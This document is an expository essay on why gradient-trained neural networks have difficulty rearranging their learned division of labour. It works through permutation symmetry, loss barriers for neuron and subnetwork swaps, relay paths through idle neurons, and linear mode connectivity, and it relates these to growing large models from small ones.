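# Why gradient-trained networks find it hard to rearrange their own structure, and what this means for growing large models from small ones

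## What training changes in a network, and what counts as rearranging it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. What it computes depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that runs to billions in large language models. Training is the search for good weights. Most training uses gradient descent, an algorithm that works out which small change to the weights would reduce the network's errors fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

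During training, different parts of a network come to do different jobs. A programmer can reorganise ordinary software by moving a function from one file to another in a single edit, but gradient descent can reach a new arrangement only through many small changes, and the network has to keep working throughout. Some arrangements may therefore be out of reach even if they would be as good as the current one or better. This limitation also affects whether developers can make a large model by enlarging a small one or have to train it from scratch.

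### Weights, loss and the update rule

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number that arrives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. In the notation of *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the output of neuron i is

Aᵢ = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Aⱼ)

where σ is the nonlinear function, bᵢ the bias and wᵢⱼ the weight on the input from neuron j. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Biases change in training just as weights do, so "weights" from here on includes them.

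The loss is the number that training tries to lower. It measures how wrong the network's outputs are across the training examples; for a language model, it is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so one can picture a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground. The gradient is the list of slopes at the current location, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves against the slopes:

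new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the step size, or learning rate, a small positive number that the developer chooses. For a small enough step, the loss changes by about the sum, over all the weights, of slope times change. The rule makes each change equal to −η times the slope, so every weight contributes −η times its slope squared, and the total is

change in loss ≈ −η × (length of the gradient)²

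Suppose a network has only two weights, with slopes of 3 and −4, and η is 0.01. The first weight goes down by 0.03, the second goes up by 0.04, and the loss falls by about 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25. No other step of the same short length would lower the loss more.

The update rule is local, meaning that it uses only the slopes of the loss at the current weights. If a much better setting of the weights lies beyond a ridge, it has no effect on the next step.

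Evolution by random mutation has trouble with changes that require several parts to alter together, because the right mutations rarely occur at once. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a single step, so the need for coordination alone doesn't stop it. Suppose a network has two identical modules and a component that ruins the output whenever the two disagree. A random mutation in one module would ruin the output, but the gradient can point towards changing both modules in the same way. Progress may still be slow, because the weights then lie in a narrow valley of the loss surface, where any sizeable step tends to raise the loss. Whether gradient descent can reach a new arrangement depends on how high the loss rises along the way, regardless of how many weights have to change.

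In real training, the loss doesn't fall at every step. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so a step can lower the loss on the batch while raising it on the full data. They also use steps too large for the approximation above. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network on all its data at once with η = 0.01 and tracked its sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent overshoots by more at each step once the curvature exceeds 2/η, here 200. The network's sharpness reached that threshold at around step 2,900, and the weights began to oscillate and the loss rose. The oscillation then pushed the weights towards a region of lower curvature, where it shrank. As training continued, the loss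 fluctuated over short stretches but fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the oscillation and found a smooth path, the central flow, along which the loss falls steadily.

Many proofs concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the loss can never rise. But a large part of training runs at the threshold just described, the "edge of stability", and *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) explains that gradient flow does not accurately model the path there. The paper instead derives the central flow as the limit of gradient descent in a valley with very steep sides, though the derivation is formal and not a rigorous proof. Results about gradient flow are therefore a guide to real training, but they need checking against experiments. The bouncing probably does little to widen the search, because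 it runs back and forth across the valley and every step still depends on the slopes at one point.

### Fixed wiring and learned division of labour

"Architecture" can refer to two things that behave very differently in training. One is the wiring, meaning the number and order of the layers, their widths, and which outputs feed which inputs. The developer chooses the wiring before training, and the update rule cannot change it because the loss has a gradient with respect to each existing weight but not with respect to adding a layer. Training can shrink a weight to zero, which effectively cuts a connection, but the weight remains part of the network.

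Methods that do change the wiring add another procedure to gradient descent. *FlowGenesis* (2026) lists several, including searches over a predefined set of designs, rules for splitting one neuron into two, and RigL, which rewires a sparse network during training while keeping its number of connections roughly constant. In *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* (2025), a standard gradient-based optimizer updates the weights, and a separate rule adds or removes neurons and connections based on statistics of recent weight changes.

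The other thing is the learned division of labour, or which part of the network does which job. It exists only as a pattern in the weights, so gradient descent has to change the weights to change it.

The transformer, the standard design for large language models, has both. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe its parts in *Speech and Language Processing*. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward layer, a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. An attention layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel at the same depth, each with its own weights. For every position, a head computes how relevant the other positions are and brings over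 a weighted mix of information from them. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this stream as a communication channel, because whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The paper also shows that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so heads in the same layer work independently. A layer, by contrast, can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones.

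All the attention heads in a layer are wired the same way. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), heads are interchangeable before training and develop distinct functions during it. Some follow grammatical relations, some attend to a fixed distance back in the text, and some pick out rare tokens. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) reproduces this in a simplified mathematical model, where the heads go through an unspecialised phase and then align with different signals one after another. In practice, many heads remain redundant. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) estimates that roughly 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, but it counts only heads whose function fits a known category, so the true share could be higher.

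Once training has settled how a model divides work among its attention heads, that division is a stable property of the particular model. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 67 open models with up to 117 billion parameters (weights). Within a model, head-by-head attention profiles computed on two halves of a set of documents had a correlation of 0.99. Between models of different architectures, the agreement was only 0.37. Token-by-token profiles agreed better across models, at 0.87, so the models attend to much the same words but divide the work among their heads differently.

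### Three kinds of swap

In a swap, two parts of a network exchange what they compute. The simplest swap involves two neurons in the same layer. Suppose neuron A has incoming weights of 1 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, while neuron B has incoming weights of −1 and 1 and an outgoing weight of −2. If the neurons exchange all their weights and their biases, the network computes exactly what it did before, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. This is called permutation symmetry. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that such a change moves the network to a different location in the landscape without changing its function. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same function.

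Two groups of equal size in one layer can be swapped in the same way. An attention head consists of four weight matrices, and swapping all four with those of another head leaves the layer's output unchanged, because that output is a sum over heads. The same holds for two equally large sets of neurons. Swapping groups moves many more weights than swapping single neurons, but it still produces a network exactly equivalent to the original.

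That is no longer certain when two subnetworks (groups of neurons, heads or layers that together do an identifiable job) sit at different depths or differ in size. A subnetwork in the third layer cannot use a result that first appears in the tenth, and a computation spread over 200 neurons may not fit into 50. Swapping two such subnetworks means that each place takes over the other's job, using a different method if necessary, without increasing the loss. Whether any setting of the weights achieves this depends on the case.

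Some evidence comes from experiments that moved layers by hand. *No Free Swap* (2026) distinguishes interchanging two layers, which keeps both but reverses their order, from replacing one layer with another, which removes a computation. In every combination tested, interchange disturbed the output no more than replacement did. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), swapping single layers did little harm to a conventionally trained language model, except near the input. Accuracy fell quickly as the swapped blocks got longer, and swapping eight-layer blocks in the middle reduced it to chance. Models that had gained layers during training were more robust, losing relatively little accuracy for blocks of up to four layers. These edits move weights without changing them, so they measure how much the order of layers matters to a finished model. They don't show whether further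 training could rebuild each layer's function in the other's position.

Swapping two neurons, or two heads, within a layer brings no benefit, because the loss is the same before and after. Such swaps are useful test cases because an equally good arrangement certainly exists, and the only question is whether training can reach it. A swap between unlike places might improve the network, for instance by giving a wide layer to a computation that needs more width. In that case, failing to make the swap would leave the network worse than it could be.

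### Uphill paths and level paths

A rise in loss along the path to a swap, called a loss barrier, can prevent the swap. Halfway along the straight line between the original network and its swapped twin, neurons A and B both have incoming weights of 0 and 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The two neurons are now identical and neither computes what A or B originally did, so the loss is usually higher. Small downhill steps do not cross this barrier, though a curved route might avoid some or all of the climb. Separately trained networks provide indirect evidence that mismatched neurons create barriers. The work that *Scale-Equivariant Alignment* builds on found that relabelling the neurons of one network to match those of another largely removes the rise in loss on the straight line between them.

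A path can also be level. The loss then doesn't block the change, but the gradient has no component along the path, so the update doesn't move the weights along it. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, for tanh networks with no redundant neurons, adding one neuron to each layer joins all the permuted copies of a solution into a single connected set. A level path then connects the network to its swapped twin. But if the solution is a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero everywhere on that path, and gradient descent stays where it is. Randomness from the choice of batches can sometimes make the weights drift along level ground, but with no particular tendency towards the swapped end.

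Extra neurons may provide a way around a loss barrier between two arrangements. If the loss is instead flat between them, training needs an added term that gives it a slope, such as a penalty on large weights.

### Two meanings of reaching a bigger model smoothly

Since gradient descent cannot add a layer, developers who want models in several sizes typically train each from scratch. *μpscaling Small Models* (2026) criticises this as wasteful because it discards the small models and repeats their training at a larger scale. People who hope to grow a small model into a large one "smoothly" can mean either of two things.

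Growing a large model from a small one can mean adding neurons or layers to a trained network and continuing gradient descent. It then matters whether the small model's division of labour is a good starting point for the larger model or an arrangement that later training cannot undo.

It can also mean that models of increasing size, each trained from its own random start, are organised alike. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a partial example. It found the same algorithm for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, in three separately trained models, though the implementations differed. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B shared one fallback behaviour, but Llama restrained it much more weakly, producing a label on 67% of the relevant test prompts against Qwen's 10%. Size also made a difference, as the one-billion-parameter model in the OLMo-2 family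 never developed one of the components the algorithm needs and never learned the task.

Neither kind of smoothness guarantees the other. Small and large models could be organised the same way even if no path of decreasing loss connects them, and a grown network could perform well with a division of labour that training from scratch at the same size would rarely produce.

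## Exchanging two neurons: the path and the rise in loss along it

Exchanging two neurons in the same layer is the easiest rearrangement to analyse, because permutation symmetry guarantees that the result works exactly as well as the original. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, trace the observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. Let W be the table of weights into a layer, with one row per neuron, b the list of biases, and V the table of weights out of the layer, with one column per neuron. A permutation matrix P reorders the rows. The replacement

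W → PW, b → Pb, V → VPᵀ

leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because Pᵀ undoes the reordering before the next layer.

Each layer can be reordered independently, so the numbers of possible orderings multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent settings for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image-recognition network. For comparison, their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸². Training ends at one of these equivalent settings, and only the random seed determines which. A very small network shows what it would take to move from one to another.

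### A network with two neurons

Suppose that the input x is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the network should simply return it, so the target is y = x. The network has two neurons, no biases, and the nonlinear function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

output = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x)

The loss is the mean squared error. Neuron 1 has w₁ = 1 and a₁ = 1, so it returns x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Neuron 2 has w₂ = −1 and a₂ = −1, so it returns x for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones. Their outputs add up to x, and the loss is zero. After the swap, neuron 1 has both weights at −1 and neuron 2 has both at 1, and the loss is again zero.

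A fraction t of the way along the straight line between these two settings, both weights of neuron 1 equal 1 − 2t and both weights of neuron 2 equal −(1 − 2t). Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, the output simplifies to

output = (1 − 2t)²·x

The average of x² is 1, so the loss is

loss = (1 − (1 − 2t)²)²

This gives a loss of 0.5625 at t = 1/4 and 1 at t = 1/2, after which the loss falls back symmetrically. At t = 1/2 all four weights are zero, and the network outputs zero for every input.

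A curved path can keep the loss lower than the straight path does, but no continuous path can keep it below 0.5 throughout. The weight w₁ has to go from 1 to −1, so at some point it equals zero. Neuron 1 then outputs 0, and only neuron 2 contributes to the network's output. A single ReLU neuron without a bias responds only to positive inputs or only to negative ones. On the other half of the inputs, the output is 0 and the squared error is x², which contributes 0.5 to the average.

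The following path reaches that limit and never exceeds it:

1. Lower a₁ from 1 to 0. The loss rises as (1 − a₁)²/2, up to 0.5.
2. Move w₁ from 1 to −1. Neuron 1 has no output weight, so the loss stays at 0.5.
3. Both neurons now have the same input weight. Move the output weight of −1 from neuron 2 to neuron 1, keeping the sum constant.
4. Move w₂ from −1 to 1, again without effect.
5. Raise a₂ from 0 to 1. The loss falls back to zero.

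The loss barrier for this swap is therefore exactly 0.5, half the rise along the straight line. Gradient descent will not climb it. During step 1, the gradient pushes a₁ back towards 1. During step 3, the gradient is zero and the loss stays at 0.5, because neither neuron responds to positive inputs and no small change to the weights can reduce the error on them. Gradient descent would not move a network placed there.

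The figure of 0.5 depends on the lack of biases. Suppose each neuron has a bias and the output has an adjustable constant. For any number s,

relu(x + s) − relu(−x − s) − s = x

so the network can slide the point at which one neuron takes over from the other, from 0 down to −3, at no cost. Neuron 2 then handles only inputs below −3, about one in 740. Removing it raises the loss to just 0.0002. It is now idle and can take over neuron 1's job, which frees neuron 1 to take on neuron 2's. Sliding the changeover point back to 0 completes the swap. Larger values of s make the barrier smaller still. What the swap costs depends on how well the network can manage, at the worst moment, with one neuron fewer.

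### A third, idle neuron

A spare neuron removes the barrier, even without biases. Neuron 3, the spare, starts with both weights at zero. The table gives each neuron's input and output weights after every step.

| Step | Neuron 1 (w, a) | Neuron 2 (w, a) | Neuron 3 (w, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 1. Set neuron 3's input weight to match neuron 1's | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
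| 2. Move the output weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| 3. Set neuron 1's input weight to match neuron 2's | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| 4. Move the output weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 5. Set neuron 2's input weight to match neuron 3's | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 6. Move the output weight from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 7. Return neuron 3's input weight to zero | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

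The odd-numbered steps change the input weight of a neuron whose output weight is zero, so the network's output doesn't change. The even-numbered steps move output weight between two neurons that compute the same thing, so their combined contribution stays the same. Halfway through step 2, for instance, neurons 1 and 3 each contribute half of relu(x). The loss is therefore zero at every point of the relay.

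*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves the same pattern for a two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error. The set of solutions is empty with one neuron, consists of two separate pieces with two neurons, and is connected with three or more.

The gradient is zero all along the relay, as on any level path between minima, so it doesn't move the network towards the swap. Random batches don't help, because each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the network's error on it, and every error is zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) lists any setting of the weights that fits all the training examples perfectly among those that gradient descent with random batches never leaves. The network can drift randomly along a level path only if some error remains or noise comes from another source.

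A penalty on large weights doesn't push the network toward the swap either. The usual penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and the swapped network has the same weights in different places, so the penalty is the same at both ends. It can also stay constant along the whole path between them. As p goes from 0 to 1, neuron 1 can shrink with both its weights equal to √(1 − p) while neuron 3 grows with both its weights equal to √p. Their combined output stays at relu(x), and the sum of squares over all three neurons stays at 4. Two similar handovers, from neuron 2 to neuron 1 and then from neuron 3 to neuron 2, complete the swap. This path also keeps w² − a² fixed for each neuron, as gradient flow must for ReLU neurons, but the gradient still has no component along it. An added term could favour the swapped arrangement only if it treated the neurons differently.

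### Merging two neurons in a larger network

Most practical networks have no perfectly idle neuron. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) describes a general method for exchanging two neurons in any layer of a multilayer network by merging them.

To exchange two neurons in the same layer, we first measure the distance d between their lists of input weights and biases. We reduce d by a small amount, hold it fixed, and run gradient descent on everything else until the loss stops falling, then repeat until d reaches zero. The two neurons now compute the same function, so we can move output weight from one to the other without changing the loss, until their output weights are equal. The neurons are then identical, and exchanging their labels changes no weights. Retracing the path with the labels exchanged brings the loss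 back down and ends at the swapped network.

Brea and colleagues call the halfway setting a permutation point. In the two-neuron example it lies in the middle of step 3, where both neurons have an input weight of −1 and an output weight of −0.5.

Permutation points are critical points, meaning that the gradient there is zero. A single neuron with input weights w and output weight a can replace the two identical neurons. The procedure has already minimised the loss over all the weights of this smaller network, so all its slopes are zero. Splitting the single neuron into two copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a gives the permutation point when γ = 1/2. Both copies have the same activity as the original, so the slope for each output weight is still zero. The slopes for the copies' input weights are γ and 1 − γ times the original slopes, so they are zero too.

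The argument holds for any γ, so the permutation point lies on a line of critical points. The argument also applies to any narrower network, whether or not its solution is good. The loss landscape of a wide network therefore contains the critical points of all narrower ones, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the embedding principle.

When the neurons feed several neurons in the next layer, each outgoing connection can be split in its own way, so the level region has one dimension for every neuron in that next layer. Brea and colleagues describe the entire region as critical points, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. The loss is the same throughout the region, but the slopes for the input weights are guaranteed to vanish only where every outgoing connection is split in the same proportion. Elsewhere in the region, a small change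 to the input weights may lower the loss. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by several of the same researchers, restricts its definition to proportional splits.

The permutation point can be a saddle, where the loss falls in some direction, or a local minimum, where it falls in none. In the two-neuron example it is a local minimum. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found such minima to be common in networks of the same simple kind. They trained networks of one to five hidden neurons, with no biases and a single output, on a function of two variables. Depending on the network's size, between 10% and 30% of runs ended on a plateau with duplicated neurons. Adding biases removed almost all of these plateaus. In realistic networks, a merged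 pair is therefore more likely to be at a saddle.

### One merge makes every reordering possible

Once two neurons have merged, moving all the output weight of one to the other leaves the first idle, so it can serve as neuron 3 in the relay above. Brea and colleagues use this to prove that all n! orderings of a layer of n neurons can be reached from a permutation point without any further change in loss.

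A network can therefore exchange two neurons without merging them with each other. A layer of n neurons contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and merging any one pair frees a neuron that can help exchange any others. If neurons A and B do very different and important jobs, the path with the lowest peak loss may be to merge two near-duplicates elsewhere in the layer, use the freed neuron to exchange A and B, and then separate the near-duplicates again. The merge with the lowest peak loss on the way to it thus sets an upper limit on the barrier for every swap in the layer. That peak may come before the permutation point.

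Brea and colleagues first tested the procedure on a toy network with two inputs, five hidden ReLU neurons and one output. They generated 1,000 random input points and labelled them with a "teacher" network. A "student" network of the same shape started with the teacher's weights, and hence with zero loss. They then reduced the distance between two of the student's neurons in 200 steps, to one ten-thousandth of its starting value, and ran gradient descent to convergence at each step. Merging neurons 1 and 3 led to the same final arrangement and loss as merging neurons 3 and 4, but merging neurons 2 and 5 led to a different arrangement with a higher loss.

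The second test used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 neurons each, with six random seeds for each size. The student learned to reproduce the ten output values of a teacher already trained on the digits. In most runs the loss rose steadily to the permutation point, which makes that point a saddle. In a few runs the loss peaked earlier. The barrier was lower in networks with wider layers, and accuracy on the training images fell only marginally at the permutation point.

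The researchers picked pairs of neurons with similar input weights, so the result shows how little a favourable merge can raise the loss but is weak evidence about a typical pair. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Still, the trend with width fits the two-neuron example, since a wide layer is more likely to contain a neuron that the others can replace.

### Would training follow such a path?

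In these experiments, an outside constraint forced the neurons together. Under ordinary gradient flow on a smooth loss, Şimşek and colleagues prove that two neurons that start out different never become identical in finite time. They illustrate this with a loss that has just two adjustable numbers:

loss = log(1 + ½((w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²))

The loss has two equivalent minima, one at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and the other at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1. At its lowest point, the ridge between them has a loss of only about 0.01. But if gradient flow starts with w₁ smaller than w₂, w₁ always stays smaller, because the two would have to become equal before crossing over, and gradient flow would then keep them equal.

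Neurons in real networks have several weights each, so two of them can swap weights without ever being identical. The theorem rules out only swaps in which the two neurons become identical at some point.

Random batches can bring neurons together. Chen and colleagues study sets of weights that training never leaves once it has entered them, and two identical neurons form such a set: they receive identical updates and so remain identical. Near the set, two effects compete. In the one-dimensional version of their analysis, with the distance from the set as the only coordinate, the set attracts training when

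(curvature of the loss) + ½ × (curvature of the noise strength) > 0

The noise strength grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. With enough noise, the neurons can merge even where the average gradient would drive them apart, and Chen and colleagues observed neurons collapsing towards one another in trained deep networks. However, merging doesn't complete a swap, because ordinary updates cannot separate two neurons that have become identical. The network remains at the halfway point, effectively using one fewer neuron.

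Experiments on larger networks offer indirect evidence that neurons mostly keep their roles during training. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained two image-recognition networks separately, matched up their neurons at the end of training, and applied the same matching to earlier snapshots of both networks. At every stage, error rose by only 3–8 percentage points along the straight line between the matched networks, compared with about 70 between trained networks without matching. If neurons had often exchanged roles in one run and not in the other, the final matching should have fitted the earlier snapshots poorly.

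### How much a supply of spare neurons helps

The relay needs only one spare neuron per layer, and Şimşek and colleagues prove the result mentioned earlier, that one extra neuron in each layer connects all the reordered copies of a minimal solution. They describe the connected set as a union of flat pieces. There are 12 pieces when a network with three hidden neurons reproduces a function that needs only two, and 60 when a network with four reproduces a function that needs three. In 24 of those 60, one neuron has an output weight of zero, and in the other 36, two neurons share the same input weights.

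Even a connected set of solutions can be hard to find. The same paper reports training networks from 50 random starts to imitate a teacher with four hidden neurons. Networks with five hidden neurons reached zero loss from only some of the starts, while networks with 45 reached it from all of them. When there are few spare neurons, the flat regions inherited from narrower networks, where training can stall, greatly outnumber the pieces of the solution set, and the reverse is true when there are many.

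More spare neurons also shorten the path between equivalent settings. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Such a network is reducible if a smaller one could compute exactly the same function. This happens when a neuron's output weight is zero, when its input weight is zero and it therefore contributes only a constant, or when two neurons have input weights and biases that are identical or exact opposites.

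Farrugia-Roberts proves that, for every reducible network, a path of straight segments connects any two parameter settings that compute its function, and the function doesn't change along the path. His basic move transfers one neuron's weights to an idle neuron in three segments. The first matches the idle neuron's input weights to the working neuron's, the second moves the output weight across, and the third resets the old neuron to zero. Exchanging two working neurons takes three such moves, or nine segments. The relay in the table needs only seven because it doesn't reset a neuron to zero before reusing it.

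If half of the neurons are enough to compute the function, seven segments suffice to connect any two equivalent settings, however many neurons have to change places. The path alternates between changing output weights and changing input weights:

1. Gather the output weights so that at least half of the neurons are idle.
2. Give idle neurons the input weights of those working neurons whose places the final arrangement also needs.
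3. Move the output weights to these copies.
4. Give the vacated neurons the input weights they will have in the final arrangement.
5. Move the output weights to them.
6. Set the input weights of the remaining idle neurons to their final values.
7. Spread the output weights over any redundant neurons as the final setting requires.

Many neurons can move at once because there is an idle place to hold each of them temporarily.

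Several assumptions limit what this means for large trained models. The theorem covers a single hidden layer, although it extends to any number of inputs and outputs. It also requires exact redundancy, and a network with random weights is almost never exactly reducible. Training may well favour settings close to reducible ones, but there the same moves would change the output slightly, and the theorem does not bound the change. Even recognising such a network can be hard. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tanh network lies close to one that needs at most a given number of neurons, so no efficient general method is known.

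Less is known about other kinds of network. ReLU neurons have equivalences that neither reordering nor rescaling explains. For example, Zhao and colleagues note that a neuron with an input weight of 0 outputs 0 whether its bias is 0 or −1. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that no general description exists of which parameter settings compute the same function in ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. The relay still works within any single layer that has an idle neuron, because it relies only on silent neurons and exact copies. Extra layers do not block this path, though they can add others that also leave the function unchanged.

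Weight penalties change how many neurons are needed to connect solutions. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) describes a "staircase of connectivity" for networks with one hidden layer trained with such a penalty. At a certain critical width, at least one optimal solution is isolated. One more neuron connects every optimal solution to its reordered copies. At a larger width, at most one more than the number of training examples, all the optimal solutions form one connected set. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that Nguyen proved a comparable guarantee in 2021 for deep networks without the penalty. If a single layer has one more neuron than there are training examples, a path joins any two settings without rising above the higher of their two losses. Language models train on far more examples than any of their layers has neurons,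 so that guarantee doesn't apply to them.

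## Exchanging two subnetworks that are not interchangeable

A swap can improve a network only if the two places differ. Besides depth and size, they can differ in how large the weights must be to do a given job. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study layers in which some weights stay fixed at preset values, so the neurons are no longer copies of one another. A neuron's realisation cost for a function is the smallest overall size its trainable weights can have while it computes that function on the inputs that actually occur. Suppose a feature depends on one input number, and a second input carries a copy of that number at a tenth of the strength. A neuron cut off from the first input can still compute the feature from the copy, but it needs a weight ten times as large, which makes a penalty on squared weights 100 times as large. This neuron and one that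 receives the first input can do each other's jobs, but one way of dividing the jobs has a much lower total realisation cost. Bürgin and colleagues argue that when such differences are large enough, separate training runs tend to give the same features to the same neurons.

### Changes that pay off only together

Suppose subnetwork A tracks open quotation marks and subnetwork B detects plural nouns. Later neurons take input from both, with weights suited to what each one supplies. If A starts to detect plural nouns instead, the neurons that use A lose the information about quotation marks. The neurons that use B gain nothing, because their weights still connect them to B. A successful swap has to change A, B and all the weights that connect either one to later neurons.

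The smallest version of the problem has two weights. Let u be the strength with which an idle neuron computes some useful feature, and v the weight with which the next layer reads that neuron. The feature reaches the output only in proportion to u·v, so for small values

loss = L₀ − c·u·v

where L₀ is the starting loss and c is a positive number. The slope for u is −c·v, and the slope for v is −c·u. If both weights are zero, both slopes are zero. Raising either weight alone has no effect, while raising both to 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.01c. Gradient descent leaves them at zero. Random batches don't help, because the slopes are zero for every training example.

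Weights are rarely exactly zero, and a small push is enough to get this pair moving. With c = 1, u = 0.001 and v = 0, gradient flow makes the sum u + v grow exponentially. If this exponential growth continued, the sum would reach 2 after 7.6 units of time, with the last doubling taking only 0.7. The need to change both weights at once causes a long delay here, but no loss barrier.

A third part can turn the delay into a barrier. Suppose the gain requires u, v and w together, and training also penalises large weights:

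loss = L₀ − u·v·w + 0.05(u² + v² + w²)

When all three weights equal s, the change in loss is 0.15s² − s³. It rises to 0.0005 at s = 0.1, returns to zero at s = 0.15 and keeps falling. Every other path from the starting point to a lower loss rises at least as high. Near zero, the penalty grows with the square of the weights and the gain only with their cube, so training shrinks small weights back to zero.

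These examples begin with idle parts. In a swap between two working subnetworks, the early changes also disrupt functions that the network needs, which raises the loss further unless spare capacity can take over those functions.

### Matching modules and evolutionary search

The two identical modules described earlier, with a component that ruins the output if they disagree, pose a different problem. Let a and b stand for the settings of the two modules, both 0 at the start, and let

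loss = 100(a − b)² + ((a + b)/2 − 1)²

The loss starts at 1. Changing a alone to 0.1 raises it to 1.90, while changing both a and b to 0.1 lowers it to 0.81. Gradient descent can still lower the loss here, even though it computes the slope for each weight with the others held fixed. A small enough change to one module lowers the loss, which is 0.9991 at a = 0.001 and b = 0. Both slopes are −1, so the update moves both modules in the same direction by the same amount.

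The disagreement term still slows training. The curvature across the valley is 400, so the step size η must stay below 2/400, or 0.005. At that step size, halving the remaining error takes about 140 steps. Without the disagreement term, a single step with η = 1 would remove the error. A stricter check makes the valley narrower and progress slower, and a check that switches on abruptly at the slightest mismatch has no useful slope.

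The modules might instead compute different things, such as an animal's size and its number of legs, and later layers might combine them so that changing any single weight does not affect the loss. Gradient descent then changes neither module. For a smooth loss, infinitesimal changes to several weights have no effect together either, because their combined effect is the sum of their individual effects. Finite changes can have an effect together. If u and v are both zero, for example, changing only one leaves u·v at zero, but changing both makes it nonzero. Little therefore prevents gradient descent from disrupting modules that must match, and it can fail to find a benefit that depends on a product of zeros.

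Evolutionary search makes random changes and keeps those that help. If the changes are very small, the ones it keeps point downhill on average, so it behaves like a slower, noisier form of gradient descent. With larger changes, the two methods differ. At u = v = 0, half of all random changes to the pair make u·v positive, so selection finds an improvement at once. In the three-weight example, a mutation that sets every weight to 0.2 lands beyond the barrier and lowers the loss by 0.002. With the matching modules, evolution has more difficulty than gradient descent, as explained earlier.

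The chance that a large random mutation will swap two subnetworks falls quickly as more weights have to change in the right proportions. In a large model, a swap could involve millions of weights, so such mutations are not a practical way to find one.

### Barriers between separately trained networks

It is hard to test directly whether a trained network has missed a better arrangement, but comparing separately trained networks gives indirect evidence. If a task can be divided among parts of a network in many ways, networks that start from different random weights should often divide it differently, and relabelling their neurons would not make them match.

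The usual test follows the straight line between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. At a fraction t of the way along it, the excess loss is

loss((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − [(1 − t)·loss(θ₁) + t·loss(θ₂)]

and the barrier is the largest value this takes. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most networks trained with random batches become linearly mode connected once someone relabels their neurons suitably. The formal version applies only above some unspecified width, so a barrier between networks of ordinary width does not refute it.

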